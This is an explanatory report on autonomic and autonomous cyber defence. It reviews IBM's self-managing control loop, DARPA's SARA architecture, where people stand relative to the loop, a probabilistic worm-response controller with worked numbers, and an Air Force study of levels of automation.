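# Autonomic and autonomous cyber defence: how far machines may take over situation awareness and command

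## What autonomic and autonomous mean, and where people stand in the loop

Cyber defence is the work of keeping computer networks running, and the data on them intact, while someone attacks them. In large organisations, a security operations centre does most of this work, using a team and tools that watch the network and handle its alerts. Someone there reads an alert, works out what it means and takes a response action, such as isolating a computer, disabling an account or restoring a server. This takes a careful person minutes, often longer, but hostile software can do a lot of harm in a few seconds. So since about the year 2000, researchers, many with military funding, have tried to have machines do parts of this work.

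Autonomic cyber defence is named after the autonomic nervous system, which runs the heart and lungs without conscious effort. The machine defends itself within limits that people set beforehand. In autonomous cyber defence, the machine chooses what to do, even in situations that nobody foresaw. Writers use the two terms interchangeably, which is a problem because the difference concerns authority as well as technology. It affects who understands the attack, who picks the response and who can still call it off.

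In an invented example, a server at an army depot holds the spare-parts records and fuel orders for units in the field. At two in the morning, a program on the server starts rapidly rewriting files, a command deletes the local backups, and a stores clerk's account logs in from a machine the clerk has never used. These are signs of ransomware, software that encrypts files so that attackers can demand payment to unlock them. But a clumsy, unannounced database upgrade could also produce the same signs.

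An automated defence has a rule to stop any program that changes more than a set number of files in a minute and send an alert. The rule will stop both the ransomware and the upgrade, but ransomware that works slowly enough to stay under the limit will keep running.

The depot's staff set an autonomic defence's goals and the actions it may take. Fuel orders must stay available, no more than an hour of data may be lost, and the software may cut a server off, suspend an account, switch to a standby machine or restore a clean copy without asking anyone. It compares the warning signs with its data on the server, finds the standby healthy, moves the orders there and cuts off the infected machine. It does this while everyone is asleep, using only actions that a person listed in advance.

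An autonomous defence might detect that the clerk's account had accessed the backup store an hour earlier, infer that the intruder wants to ruin the backups first, and choose a response that nobody had listed in advance. For example, it might leave the infected server running as bait, fill it with false orders and move the real ones to a neighbouring base. This could work well, but it could also strand a convoy whose drivers were still getting their fuel points from the old server, and the officer responsible for the depot would not find out until the morning.

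### The nervous system and the control loop

IBM first used the term "autonomic computing" in 2001, according to a survey by Huebscher and McCann. Paul Horn, IBM's director of research, presented the idea to the National Academy of Engineering on 8 March that year, according to Ganek and Corbi's *The dawning of the autonomic computing era* (2003). Horn was mainly worried about complexity, and attackers were a small part of his concern. Ganek and Corbi attributed about 40 per cent of computer outages to operator error, which they blamed on systems that had become too hard to understand, run by staff who had seconds to make decisions.

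IBM's *autonomic computing* (2001), the manifesto that followed Horn's speech, took the body's autonomic nervous system as its model. That system controls the heartbeat, checks blood sugar and adjusts the pupils, leaving a person free to think about what to do rather than how to do it. A company should likewise be able to set a policy, such as one for security, and have the computer system work out the details. IBM took care to distinguish this from artificial intelligence. According to the manifesto, the obstacle had little to do with building thinking machines.

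Military researchers were already using the word "autonomic". In *SARA*, a paper from MIT Lincoln Laboratory dated two weeks after Horn's speech, Lewandowski, Van Hook and colleagues (2001) look back on a programme called Autonomic Information Assurance at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. They make the same comparison with the nervous system as Horn, but they do so because people cannot react quickly enough to fast or very broad attacks. The two groups applied the same metaphor to different problems, which probably led to some of the later confusion about the word.

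The most durable result of IBM's effort is a diagram of a self-managing system. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) divides such a system into the thing being managed, here the depot's server, and an autonomic manager, the software that watches and controls it. The manager reads the server through sensors and changes it through effectors. It runs a cycle of four steps: monitor, analyse, plan and execute. All four draw on a shared store of knowledge.

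On the depot's server, monitoring would collect details and, in the words of slides from IBM (2004), organise them into situations that need analysis. Several hundred log lines about the file changes, the missing backups and the odd login would become one event. Analysis would determine whether anything has to change, for example by checking whether an upgrade is scheduled and whether this clerk ever works at night. Planning would put the responses in order, because cutting off the server before the standby is running would leave the depot with no fuel orders. Execution would send the commands. The knowledge used in these steps would include a map of which machines depend on which, the staff's policies, the permitted responses and a record of past incidents. The cycle would then return to monitoring, so the software could check whether the encryption has stopped.

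How much the software decides depends on how people write the policy. Kephart and Chess allow for rules and for utility functions, which are formulas that score each possible outcome. With a rule, staff decide that if encryption is detected on a server, the software switches to the standby. With a utility function, they state how bad a lost hour of orders is compared with a spreading infection, and the software picks the action whose outcome scores best. Kephart and Chess expected such objectives to replace fixed behaviour, and they counted autonomy among the software's traits. Taken far enough, IBM's vision of autonomic computing leads to systems that most people would call autonomous, so the origin of the word "autonomic" does not settle where the border between the two lies.

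The IBM researchers were clearer about the order in which people would let go. Kephart and Chess thought that software would begin by gathering information for administrators, go on to suggest actions, and at last take the lower-level decisions itself. Ganek and Corbi set out five levels, an early example of a scale of automation:

- basic, where staff run each part of the system by hand
- managed, where tools collect the data in one place and staff analyse it and act
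- predictive, where the system recommends actions and staff approve and start them
- adaptive, where the system acts and staff check its performance against agreed targets
- autonomic, where business policy governs the system and staff change the objectives.

A system no longer needs a person's approval to act once it moves from the predictive level to the adaptive level. Ganek and Corbi expected organisations to take that step as the technology improved and people grew more comfortable with its advice, and Kephart and Chess wrote similarly of growing faith. Comfort is a poor guide to when to take this step in cyber defence. A system that has given good advice on disk space for two years has earned some trust on that subject, but very little on how to handle an intruder who is trying to fool it.

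### Rival definitions

Lewandowski and colleagues call a response autonomic if a system takes it automatically, without a person intervening in real time, and if it relies on human knowledge and policy programmed in advance. One fixed rule is enough, so the file-counting rule on the depot's server is autonomic by this definition. Their simplest example is a wrapper, a small program that intercepts an application's requests to the operating system and can refuse them, for instance when the application tries to open a forbidden directory.

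In their editorial *Preparing for a Future of Critical Infrastructure under Autonomic Control*, Oehmen and Clements (2019) of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory contrast autonomic control with automation by if-then rules, which work only if someone can list the situations in advance. They argue that such rules may be enough for hurricanes, whose likelihood can be estimated, but not for cyber threats, which are as boundless as human imagination. In their usage, an autonomic system has to understand its own state, reason about it within set bounds, act, and explain itself to the people who supervise it. They do not separate autonomic from autonomous, however, and also describe these systems as taking autonomous action.

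Pilling (2015), in *Issues Regarding the Future Application of Autonomous Systems to Command and Control*, a review for Australia's defence science organisation, says that the literature has no single accepted definition of autonomy. His working scheme is a spectrum from automatic to autonomous systems. An automatic system is rigid, like a traffic light on a timer. An automation, such as an autopilot, can be complicated, but its designers understand its inputs and outputs, and it typically shuts down or hands control back when inputs fall outside its design. An autonomous system encounters inputs that nobody foresaw and may respond in ways that nobody foresaw, so no one can test every case.

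Pilling treats being autonomic as separate from that spectrum. An autonomic system can measure its own health and performance, and can report trouble or reconfigure itself. By that definition, the depot's defence is autonomic if it detects that an attacker has flooded its sensors, whether a person or a machine then decides what to do about the ransomware.

Pilling's best evidence that this capacity supports autonomy is a logistics system. DARPA's Advanced Logistics Project and its successor, Ultralog, used software agents to draw up supply plans and monitor their execution. Ultralog had to keep working under attack while losing up to 45 per cent of its processing power, memory and network capacity, with its capability falling by no more than 20 per cent and its performance by no more than 30 per cent. Citing Carrico and Greaves, Pilling reports that the project demonstrated this in its final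 year. As the system grew, its builders had to add agents solely to manage and stabilise the others. The evidence is limited to a demonstration because Ultralog never went into operational use, for reasons Pilling says are unclear.

Theron, Kott and colleagues use uncertainty to distinguish automation from autonomy. Their chapter, which opens *Adaptive Autonomous Secure Cyber Systems* (edited by Jajodia, Cybenko and colleagues, 2020), describes a NATO group's design for a defensive agent. In their account, automation performs set tasks by set rules where uncertainty is low and well described, while autonomy is a system's capacity to decide on its own course of action, without help from operators, where the surroundings are uncertain and challenging. This seems the most useful of the definitions, but uncertainty is not enough to separate the two, because it belongs to the surroundings and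 comes in degrees. When an attacker tries something new, the file-counting rule fails rather than becoming autonomous. An autonomous system differs in that it can still choose a sensible course of action, or at least tries to.

These terms have no settled meaning, so a label on a product or paper is weak evidence of what the machine does. This report defines them as follows. An *automated* defence carries out set tasks by set rules, in conditions its designers foresaw. An *autonomic* defence regulates and defends itself without a person acting in real time, within goals, rules and responses that people set in advance. An *autonomous* defence chooses its own course of action under uncertainty, including in situations its designers did not list.

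Some systems do not fit neatly under either definition. Software that has learned for itself when to isolate a server, but can choose only from responses that people listed, is autonomic in what it may do and closer to autonomous in how it decides. It is better to describe both aspects than to give it a single label.

### Situation awareness and command

An older idea, situation awareness, helps to identify which tasks are moving from people to machines. The standard definition, which Pilling quotes, comes from the human-factors researcher Endsley and has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting their state into the near future. At the depot, perception is knowing that files are changing and backups have gone. Comprehension is recognising ransomware and knowing that this server carries tomorrow's fuel orders, which cannot be learned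 from the file changes alone. Projection is seeing that the backup store is next.

Command and control is the exercise of authority over forces and resources to accomplish a mission. *Humans and Their Impact on Cyber Agility* (Phister, 2012) lists its functions, taken from a 2011 Pentagon briefing. Organising means aligning separate units and their processes so that they work together. Understanding means grasping what the information about a situation implies. Planning sets out how to use resources for a desired outcome, deciding selects a course of action, directing puts the resources to work, and monitoring observes and assesses the effects of a decision.

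Neither list was made for IBM's cycle, but both fit it reasonably well:

| Step of the cycle | Level of situation awareness | Command function | At the depot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, which all steps share | Background to all three levels | Organise | Staff record who depends on the server, who answers for it and what the software may do |
| Monitor | Perception | Monitor | The software gathers the file changes, the deleted backups and the odd login |
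| Analyse | Comprehension and projection | Understand | The signs point to ransomware, and the backup store is next |
| Plan | Projection of what each response would do | Plan, decide | Move the fuel orders to the standby, then cut off the server |
| Execute | None directly; the results feed the next round of perception | Direct | The commands go out to the two servers |

The military list and IBM's cycle differ most at "decide", which is a separate step only in the military list. In IBM's cycle, analysis establishes that something must change, planning works out what, and execution follows. A designer who builds the cycle as drawn therefore has to add a place for a person to say yes or no, which the cycle allows. The US Air Force has a cycle with the same initials (monitor, assess, plan, execute) for producing the order that tasks its air operations.

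Sources also disagree about whether a machine can hold these roles at all. A set of Air Force measures that Phister reproduces places awareness in the minds of leaders and their staffs, "not in computers". In Pilling's glossary, people and automated systems can each hold part of a common awareness. There is a similar dispute about command. Pigeau and McCann, whom Pilling quotes, define command as the creative expression of human will, and on that view a machine can help with control but can never command. The dispute has only a modest practical consequence for the depot, where software can do the work in every row of the table but an officer must still answer for it.

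### Before, on, in and after the loop

Phister, of the Air Force Research Laboratory, described four positions a person can take in relation to such a cycle, each with its own timescale. His running example is INFOCON, a system of alert conditions for US military networks.

People *before* the loop spend days to months preparing courses of action for conditions that may arise. A person *on* the loop works over minutes to hours, waiting until the system reaches a decision point, making the decision, and letting the system run by itself to the next one. A person *in* the loop manages events as they happen, over milliseconds to seconds. A person *after* the loop takes minutes to hours to assess how well the response worked. At the depot, the staff who wrote the list of permitted responses last month would be before the loop, the duty officer who takes a call at ten past two and approves the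 standby would be on it, a technician stopping programs by hand while files disappear would be in it, and whoever reviews the response the next morning would be after it.

Phister and Pilling would classify the duty officer differently. Phister places the officer on the loop. Pilling's glossary, which follows the more common usage, would place the same officer *in* the loop because the machine waits for approval. In Pilling's sense, a person on the loop approves nothing and steps in only to overrule a bad decision. When Phister preferred "on" to "in", he was comparing approval at a few set points with hands-on control of everything. Readers who assume the common meanings will wrongly think that he favoured dropping approval.

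Phister's ranking also needs care because he postulates, by his own account, that a person in the loop gives the least agile cyber defence of the four positions. The accompanying charts carry notes that their data are not actual values. The result also follows partly from his definitions, since he defines being in the loop as acting within milliseconds or seconds, which people do badly. He allows that a person in the loop does little harm in a low-intensity engagement that leaves minutes or hours to think, but this does not fit well with that timescale. He concludes that some combination of the four would work best, depending on the mission. That is sensible, as is the point that nobody can approve each step of an attack that runs at machine speed. However, he did not measure how many attacks run that fast or how much damage they do before a person could respond.

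From here on, this report follows the more common usage of these terms but keeps Phister's two outer positions, before and after the loop. A human in the loop must approve an action before the machine takes it. A human on the loop watches the machine act and can stop or reverse what it does. A human before the loop sets goals, rules and permitted responses in advance, and a human after the loop reviews what the machine did.

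One system can use all four. The depot might let its software suspend accounts with the duty officer on the loop, make it wait for approval before anything that interrupts the fuel orders, and review both kinds of action in the morning. It is therefore more informative to ask whether a human is in the loop for a single response action than for a whole system. It also helps to ask whether the person can undo the action, because nobody can stop a command that takes a second to run. Someone can reconnect an isolated server a few minutes later, but can restore a wiped one only if there is a copy. In the NATO design, the agents partly determine where the person stands, since they turn to people only when they reach their own limits.

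### What machine learning can change

Machine learning can be used in three places, with different risks. It can recognise the situation, as when a program trained on thousands of infections labels the activity on the depot's server as ransomware and a rule written by staff determines what happens next. It can choose the response, as when a policy learned through training picks between isolating the server and restoring it. Or it can change the rules themselves, adjusting the software's thresholds and limits as it runs, so that the rules in force are no longer exactly those the staff approved. Only this third use directly changes what people decided before the loop began, although a mistaken label can trigger a sound rule on the wrong machine. Pilling thought learning helpful but not strictly necessary for autonomy, and he warned that such systems will make occasional errors and that people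 have no general way to see how they reached a conclusion. Lewandowski and colleagues were more sceptical in 2001. They argued that an attack would be over before a system could learn from it, and that an attacker could gradually train the defence to accept worse and worse behaviour. Training a system in advance partly answers the first objection, but the second still applies to any defence that keeps learning from a network in which the attacker is already active.

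## DARPA's autonomic response research, 1999 to 2004

In 2001, Lewandowski and colleagues were designing the Survivable Autonomic Response Architecture (SARA), a defence that would rely on what people had programmed into it beforehand. They doubted that a defence could overcome an attack by learning. SARA came out of DARPA's Autonomic Information Assurance programme, which had hypothesised that defenders need fast responses to counter advanced attackers, and that coordinated responses work better than the ones each machine makes on its own.

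The two hypotheses are in tension, because a machine that consults the rest of the network before acting knows more but acts later. SARA was an attempt to combine speed with coordination, and its first purpose was to serve as a test bed for the hypotheses. DARPA had some experience with such tests. *Lessons learned in using live red teams in IA experiments* (2003) reports more than a dozen laboratory experiments since April 1999 in which a red team, a group playing the attacker, took on the defences.

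### A worm that doubled every few seconds

The attack that best fits the case for speed is the Slammer worm, which began to spread on 25 January 2003, almost two years after the SARA paper. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone's help, and Slammer did so through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. David Moore and colleagues reconstructed the outbreak in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) and found that the number of infected machines at first doubled about every 8.5 seconds. Within ten minutes the worm had reached more than 90 per cent of the vulnerable machines on the internet, and it infected at least 75,000 in all. At the early rate, one infected machine becomes more than a hundred in a minute, about the time a person needs to read an alert and begin to assess it.

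Keromytis, Parekh and colleagues (2003) argued in *A Holistic Approach to Service Survivability* that Slammer had shown the average IT department to be too slow, and that it would remain too slow for future worms. They partly blamed intrusion detection software, which produced long logs of every possible attack and left someone to read them, work out which attacks were real, and think of a response. They compared fast network attacks to the military idea of getting inside an enemy's decision cycle, which means acting too quickly for the other side to organise a defence.

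Slammer supports a narrower claim than DARPA's hypothesis. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw six months earlier, so an organisation that had installed it did not need a fast response to this worm. The hypothesis was also about advanced attackers, who do not always act quickly. A foreign intelligence service that wants to read the depot's fuel orders for a year would prefer not to rewrite any files. If the depot's staff discover it, they may well have an afternoon to decide what to do. A person is too slow to respond only when the attack moves fast, regardless of the attacker's skill.

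### SARA's inner and outer loops

SARA divides the work among four kinds of component. Sensors report events without assessing them, and detectors examine those reports in context for signs of a threat. Arbitrators choose a response, and responders carry it out. These roles correspond to the monitor, analyse, plan and execute stages of IBM's cycle.

On the depot's server, an inner loop would start when a sensor reports that a program is rewriting hundreds of files. A detector recognises the pattern, a simple arbitrator applies a rule that someone wrote in advance, and a responder stops the program. All of this happens on the server, without having to cross the network, so the loop can act almost as soon as the trouble starts. It then sends out a report of the threat and its response.

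In the outer loop, an arbitrator with a view of the whole network combines these reports with those from other machines and with information about the mission the network is supporting. It compares the benefits and drawbacks of each possible response, including the damage it would do if the alert were false. It then sends directives to responders on as many machines as necessary, and they confirm that they have acted. Because this process takes time, SARA keeps the inner loop as well.

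Lewandowski and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong without the outer loop. Local software on a machine under attack blocks all traffic in and out, which may be the best response for that machine. But the machine is the name server, which translates the names of other computers into the addresses needed to reach them. Without it, computers across the network can no longer find what they need for their mission, and the defence has done more harm than the attacker might have done. The researchers compare this to pulling a hand away from something hot and hitting whatever is behind it.

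To avoid that mistake, the outer loop needs a record of which machine is the name server and who depends on it. SARA keeps this in a system model with three layers. The bottom layer holds the hardware, the middle one the programs and files, and the top one the mission's plans, tasks and goals. Links between the layers let an arbitrator trace the effects of a response upwards, from a server to the orders it handles and then to the convoy waiting for fuel. This model would give SARA what situation awareness research calls comprehension. It is also where a serious error would be easiest to make. If someone moves the fuel orders to another server without updating the model, the outer loop will protect the wrong machine, and it will have the whole network available to do so. All the components have to share one model, because otherwise two of them could interpret the same message differently and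 take conflicting actions.

SARA can carry both concrete and abstract directives, and the paper does not settle how specific they should be. A concrete directive orders a particular action, such as closing a particular connection, so the arbitrator has to know exactly what each responder can do. An abstract directive states an aim and lets the responder work out how to meet it. This requires less of the arbitrator, but the responder then needs its own situation awareness to avoid breaking something else while carrying out the request. Military commanders face a similar choice when giving orders to subordinates.

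Most of the engineering went into communication, since the outer loop is useless without it. Every component sends the same amount of data at regular intervals, even when it has nothing to report, so that an eavesdropper cannot tell which components are working together. Each component sends its data to all the others, which keep their own copies, so a machine that loses its connection can continue with the last data it received. To keep this manageable on a large network, SARA groups components into nested cells, the smallest of which is a single computer. A controller at each cell's boundary passes on only the data that the next level needs.

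SARA had not been built when the paper appeared. Its designers had done a good deal of analysis and planned to build part of it for experiments later in 2001. The architecture would carry information to and from an outer-loop arbitrator, but it did not include a method for choosing responses, so someone still had to invent an arbitrator that could use the information well. The paper argues that more context guarantees responses at least as good as those based on local information. That would be true of a perfect arbitrator with accurate data and enough time. A real one can be misled by an outdated report or decide after the worm has already spread. Lewandowski and colleagues wanted experiments to test whether the benefits of coordination outweigh its drawbacks.

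### Responses that an attacker can trigger

Relying on the inner loop alone is also risky because an attacker can predict a fixed response and plan around it, or trigger it on purpose. If the depot's software suspends any account after five wrong passwords, someone can shut out every clerk by typing five wrong passwords for each of them, without breaking into anything. Lewandowski and colleagues warned of this kind of trick, in which a carefully made but harmless action could lead a defence to deny service to its own users.

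More sophisticated responses have the same problem. Keromytis and colleagues proposed a system called SABER that could, among other things, move a running service to another computer when its current one was attacked. They recognised that an attacker who could find each new location might keep the service constantly moving, even though each move would be a sensible reaction to a real threat.

The outer loop would help against simple tricks. An arbitrator that sees all the clerks' accounts failing at once, from one address, has grounds to block the address and leave the accounts alone. But the outer loop also increases the damage an attacker could do, because fooling an arbitrator with authority over the network can cut off many machines, whereas fooling a local rule usually cuts off only one. The SARA paper requires that an attacker not be able to trigger a response that needlessly denies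 service. It also acknowledges that no comprehensive techniques existed for making coordinated response systems resist exploitation, so the requirement was largely aspirational.

This objection remains the most relevant because it applies however a machine picks its response. Rules written by people, formulas that weigh costs and policies learned through training all act on evidence that the attacker can partly control. Designers can limit the damage, for example by capping how many accounts the software may suspend in an hour, but a cap also limits the defence against a real attack.

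The objection that machine learning is too slow has held up less well. Lewandowski and colleagues accepted that learning from an attack improves the response to the next one of the same kind, and that one machine can learn from an attack on another, but the first machine attacked gets no such benefit. This is a good argument against a defence that starts with no training. It is much weaker against the defences that researchers later trained on thousands of simulated attacks before installation, though it still applies when one of these meets an attack unlike any in its training. Any defence that goes on learning in use also still risks being gradually mistrained.

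They were nearly as dissatisfied with the obvious alternative. Some prototypes listed every state the network could be in and every action an attacker might take, with a response for each pair. Even if anyone could complete such a list, it would be a large set of if-then rules that a small change to the network would break. They still thought both approaches worth having, since each makes an attacker's work harder, but in the long run they wanted a compact model that could replace the rules and scale to different networks.

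### The 2001 experiment

When SARA had not yet been built, DARPA's Information Assurance programme tested automatic response in an experiment that Kewley and Bouchard (2001) describe in *DARPA Information Assurance Program dynamic defense experiment summary*. The programme's "grand hypothesis" was that changing the structure of a defence as events unfold makes a system more secure. The experiment tested one part of this hypothesis, that autonomic response mechanisms can improve security by thwarting an attack while it is under way. DARPA usually modelled its red teams on a well-funded opponent, such as a foreign intelligence agency.

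In most cases the experimenters ran an attack against a system that could only prevent and detect, then repeated it with response switched on. Using the same attack twice is a good design because any difference between the runs is unlikely to come from one attack being harder than another. The experiment supported the hypothesis.

That is encouraging, but a single success is enough to confirm the hypothesis that automatic response *can* thwart an attack. An organisation deciding whether to hand over control would want to know what share of attacks it stops. The order of the runs matters too. If the attackers repeated their attack unchanged, the defence had an easier task than it would against a real intelligence agency, which would try something else after its first failure. If they adapted, they had the advantage of having already seen the system once. Runs that all include attacks also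 cannot show what the response does when nobody is attacking, when every alert is false and every action interrupts somebody's work.

### A controller that weighs uncertain alerts

In *Feedback Control Applied to Survivability*, Kreidl and Frazier (2004) are mainly concerned with false alerts. Their work, supported by a US Navy systems centre, protects a single web server, so it belongs to SARA's inner loop. They hoped that a machine able to hold out by itself would give slower, coordinated defences elsewhere time to act. Their inner loop keeps a running estimate of how far an attack has got and chooses a response based on that estimate and the consequences of a mistake, rather than reacting by reflex.

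The mathematical name for this kind of problem is a partially observable Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything about the past that matters for the future. "Partially observable" means that the controller cannot see the state and has to infer it from unreliable signs. Such a problem has these ingredients:

- states, the situations the server might really be in
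- responses, the actions open to the controller, including doing nothing
- observations, the signs it receives, which may mislead
- transition probabilities, which give the chance of moving from one state to another after a given response
- observation probabilities, which give the chance of each sign in each state
- costs, which measure how bad each combination of state, response and next state is.

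In Kreidl and Frazier's tests, the server could be in one of six states: free of attack, or with a worm scanning it for weaknesses, breaking in, downloading the worm's files, installing them, or using the server to attack others. The controller could kill a suspicious program, call for recovery, or wait in one of two ways, which differed in how they set the alert thresholds.

The observations came from a commercial product that tracked activity in the server's operating system, network connections and individual programs, and measured how far each differed from normal. Five times a second, the controller averaged the measurements from each source and compared the average with a threshold to label that source "safe" or "alert". The three labels together gave eight possible observations.

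The controller then updates its estimate. Let *b*(*s*) be the probability it currently gives to state *s*, *u* the response it has just made, and *z* the new observation. In standard notation, the new probability of state *s′* is

*b′*(*s′*) = P(*z* | *s′*, *u*) × Σₛ P(*s′* | *s*, *u*) *b*(*s*) ÷ P(*z* | *b*, *u*)

The sum gives the predicted probability of *s′* by adding up the chances of moving there from every state the server might have been in. The term in front adjusts this prediction according to how well *s′* would explain the observation. The division only makes the probabilities of all the states add up to one. The controller starts the next round from the new estimate, so it does not have to store the whole history of alerts.

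To choose a response, the controller looks for the *u* that makes the expected cost as small as possible:

*u* = the response that minimises Σₛ *b*(*s*) *C*(*s*, *u*)

Here *C*(*s*, *u*) is the long-run cost of making response *u* when the true state is *s* and responding as well as possible from then on. It includes the damage from successful attacks and the harm done by defending, such as the loss of a harmless program. The best later responses depend on later estimates, so in the exact solution *C* changes with *b*, and nobody can compute it for most practical problems.

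### An illustrative update over two alerts

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the depot has only two states, "quiet" and "attack", and the controller starts with a 1 per cent estimate for "attack". An attack has a 1 per cent chance of beginning in each quiet step and, once begun, continues. The sensor raises an alert in 5 per cent of quiet steps and 60 per cent of steps under attack.

The predicted probability of an attack at the first step is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01, or 0.0199. When an alert arrives, the weight for an attack is 0.0199 × 0.60 = 0.0119, and the weight for a quiet server is 0.9801 × 0.05 = 0.0490. The probability of an attack is now 0.0119 / (0.0119 + 0.0490), or about 20 per cent.

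At the second step, the predicted probability of an attack is 0.196 + 0.804 × 0.01 = 0.204. Another alert arrives, so the weights become 0.204 × 0.60 = 0.122 for an attack and 0.796 × 0.05 = 0.040 for a quiet server, and the estimate rises to about 75 per cent. Without this alert, it would have fallen to about 10 per cent.

Suppose also that the long-run cost of waiting is fixed at 20 during an attack and 0 otherwise, and the long-run cost of killing a program is fixed at 2 during an attack and 10 otherwise.

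| Illustrative example | Estimate for "attack" | Expected cost of waiting | Expected cost of killing | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any alert | 1% | 0.2 | 9.9 | Wait |
| After one alert | 20% | 3.9 | 8.4 | Wait |
| After two alerts | 75% | 15.1 | 4.0 | Kill |

A rule that reacts to every alert would have killed a program after the first alert, when there was still an 80 per cent chance that nothing was wrong.

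The calculation assumes that the two alerts are independent once the state is known, so one alert does not make the next more likely. Kreidl and Frazier say this assumption usually fails in practice. A backup job that sets off the sensor in one step will probably set it off again in the next. The second alert then adds very little evidence, and the true probability of an attack stays much closer to 20 per cent than to 75. Because the controller counts the same evidence twice, it kills the backup job.

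### Tests against a worm

The tests used a few desktop computers on a laboratory network. One acted as the web server, while the others requested pages and could release a version of Ramen, a real worm that attacked Linux machines. Kreidl and Frazier could give the worm one of three ways to break in and one of two scanning tools. They trained the model on one of the six combinations, with the server under light load. The recordings of normal activity lasted about twenty minutes. Each attack lasted a couple of minutes, and the worm finished breaking in and installing itself within tens of seconds.

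The controller chooses its response using three thresholds set by hand, because the ideal response from the equation above took too much computation. It waits as long as its confidence that there is no attack is high enough. Otherwise, it requests recovery if the signs point strongly to a worm that has finished its work. If they point to a break-in, a download or an installation, it kills the program that most recently looked abnormal. In the remaining cases it keeps waiting, with the alternative alert thresholds. The tests therefore examine the estimate quite directly, but they do not show how well a cost-minimising controller would perform.

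The worm ran to completion when the controller was unable to act. When switched on, the controller responded in under a second and stopped the worm before it gained control of the server. It also killed a harmless program after an unusually dense run of alerts, while the worm was still scanning. At the depot, the same mistake might have stopped the program handling the fuel orders.

The next test used a worm whose method of breaking in was absent from the training data. The controller identified the attack's stage less accurately, but it killed the intruder's access as soon as the break-in succeeded. Kreidl and Frazier describe this as defeating an attack the system had never seen. That description is fair but limited, because the new worm used the same scanning tool and then went through the same stages of downloading and installing. A worm like Slammer, which fitted into a single network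 packet, would have skipped almost all of those stages, leaving the controller little to recognise before the server began attacking others.

The last comparison was with a simpler controller that had the same sensors and responses but treated any alert as proof of an attack. Both stopped the worm, but in the three minutes of normal work beforehand, the simple controller targeted harmless programs three times and the probabilistic one never did. This is the most useful result in the paper because it measures the harm automatic defence can do when there is no attack. The simple controller was a weak baseline, though, since a hand-written rule that waited for two or three alerts in a row might have closed much of the gap with far less mathematics.

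Kreidl and Frazier acknowledge that each of these results comes from a single run, and they call for experiments large enough to measure the gain with statistical significance. They also planned to test heavier loads on the server and cleverer, more persistent worms. An attacker who understood the controller would be a particularly hard test. The controller kills whichever program most recently looked abnormal, so such an attacker might send requests that make the web server itself behave oddly, causing the controller to shut it down.

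### What people still did

In Kreidl and Frazier's experiments, the controller killed programs without human approval. It involved a person only when it determined that the worm had succeeded. In a real installation, it would then halt the server and ask an administrator to step in, but in the laboratory it only displayed a message. SARA's operators also had a limited role. They could monitor the system, configure it and "make suggestions", but the paper describes no step at which a person approves or reverses a response. Keromytis and colleagues built SABER to operate independently, though they let owners of fragile networks run it with people involved.

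People did most of their work before the control loop began. Kreidl and Frazier chose the situations the controller could recognise, the responses it could make, and the costs and thresholds it used. They had to guess how likely an attack was to begin, because they could not estimate this from recordings. They estimated most of the other probabilities by counting events in the recorded runs, so a small part of the controller's assessment of a situation came from data rather than human judgement.

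People had the most control over the machine through the costs they set. In the depot example, killing a harmless program costs 10. An officer who knows that the program might be handling fuel orders for a convoy could set the cost at 60 instead. After two alerts, killing the program would have an expected cost of 16.2, against 15.1 for waiting, so the controller would wait instead of killing it on the same evidence. The officer would have made that decision weeks earlier by choosing a number, without knowing which program would be at stake or what else would be happening at the time.

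## An Air Force experiment on sharing network defence between a person and a machine

In *Cognitive Augmentation for Network Defense*, a master's thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology, Emge (2013) argued that people are badly suited to watching software that acts by itself and stepping in if it goes wrong. Organisations had usually either automated a task completely or left it manual. Emge, a US Air Force captain, looked for a division of work that would keep an administrator aware of the network without losing the machine's speed.

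### Losing track and trusting too much

Human-factors researchers had already described what happens to people who only monitor a system, which they call the out-of-the-loop problem. Suppose the depot's software has dealt with every alert for six months and then fails during an attack. The duty officer has to work out which servers are still running and what the software has already changed, using commands the officer has not used in months.

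In *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task with an expert system, software that applies rules taken from specialists, and then had the system fail. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. The amount of awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. The researchers thought the most likely cause was that people had stopped working through the information and were only receiving it. If so, a better display will not be enough, and people need to keep doing some of the work.

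Automation bias is the habit of accepting a machine's output without checking it. The officer may miss an intruder because the software raised no alert, or may follow a wrong recommendation even when other information on the screen contradicts it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people on a simulated flight with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended decisions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the people who flew without it did better. The participants were student volunteers, 80 according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), so the result may not apply to trained pilots.

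The two problems often occur together, but an officer can have one without the other. An officer who has lost track may know it and hurry to catch up, while one with automation bias may never look at the necessary information even though it is all on the screen.

Neither experiment involved a computer network. Emge borrowed his remedy, intermediate levels of automation, from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber had tested a range of such levels on a control task, hoping to keep operators involved.

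### A scale based on severity

Researchers have used scales of automation since at least 1978, when Sheridan and Verplank published one. Many of these scales, such as Ganek and Corbi's five levels at IBM, grade how much of a task the machine does.

Emge's scale is based instead on the impact of each alert, which a program rated from 1 to 7. A rating of 7 meant that the machine under attack was vulnerable and could suffer heavy data loss or disruption, and a rating of 1 meant that the attack could not work on this network. The level of automation was the lowest rating that the expert system handled. It left alerts below that threshold to the administrator, so a low threshold meant a lot of automation.

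| Level | What the expert system did | What the administrator did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Resolved every alert and listed what it had done | Watched, and could reverse or add to its actions |
| 5 | Resolved the more severe alerts, about 75% of the total | Had to resolve the other 25%, and could still change what the expert system did |
| 6 | Resolved only alerts with an impact of 7, under 1% of the total | Had to resolve nearly everything |
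| 8 | Resolved nothing, because no alert could reach the threshold | Had to resolve everything |

At level 1 the administrator is on the loop. At level 5 the administrator stays on the loop for severe attacks but makes the decisions about mild ones. This division makes sense because delay does the most harm when an attack is severe. But the alerts left to people at level 5 were denial-of-service attacks from inside the network and attempts to flood mailboxes, and Emge says that people could ignore either kind without major consequences. It is unclear whether handling these alerts prepares the administrator to take over when the expert system mishandles an attack on the fuel orders.

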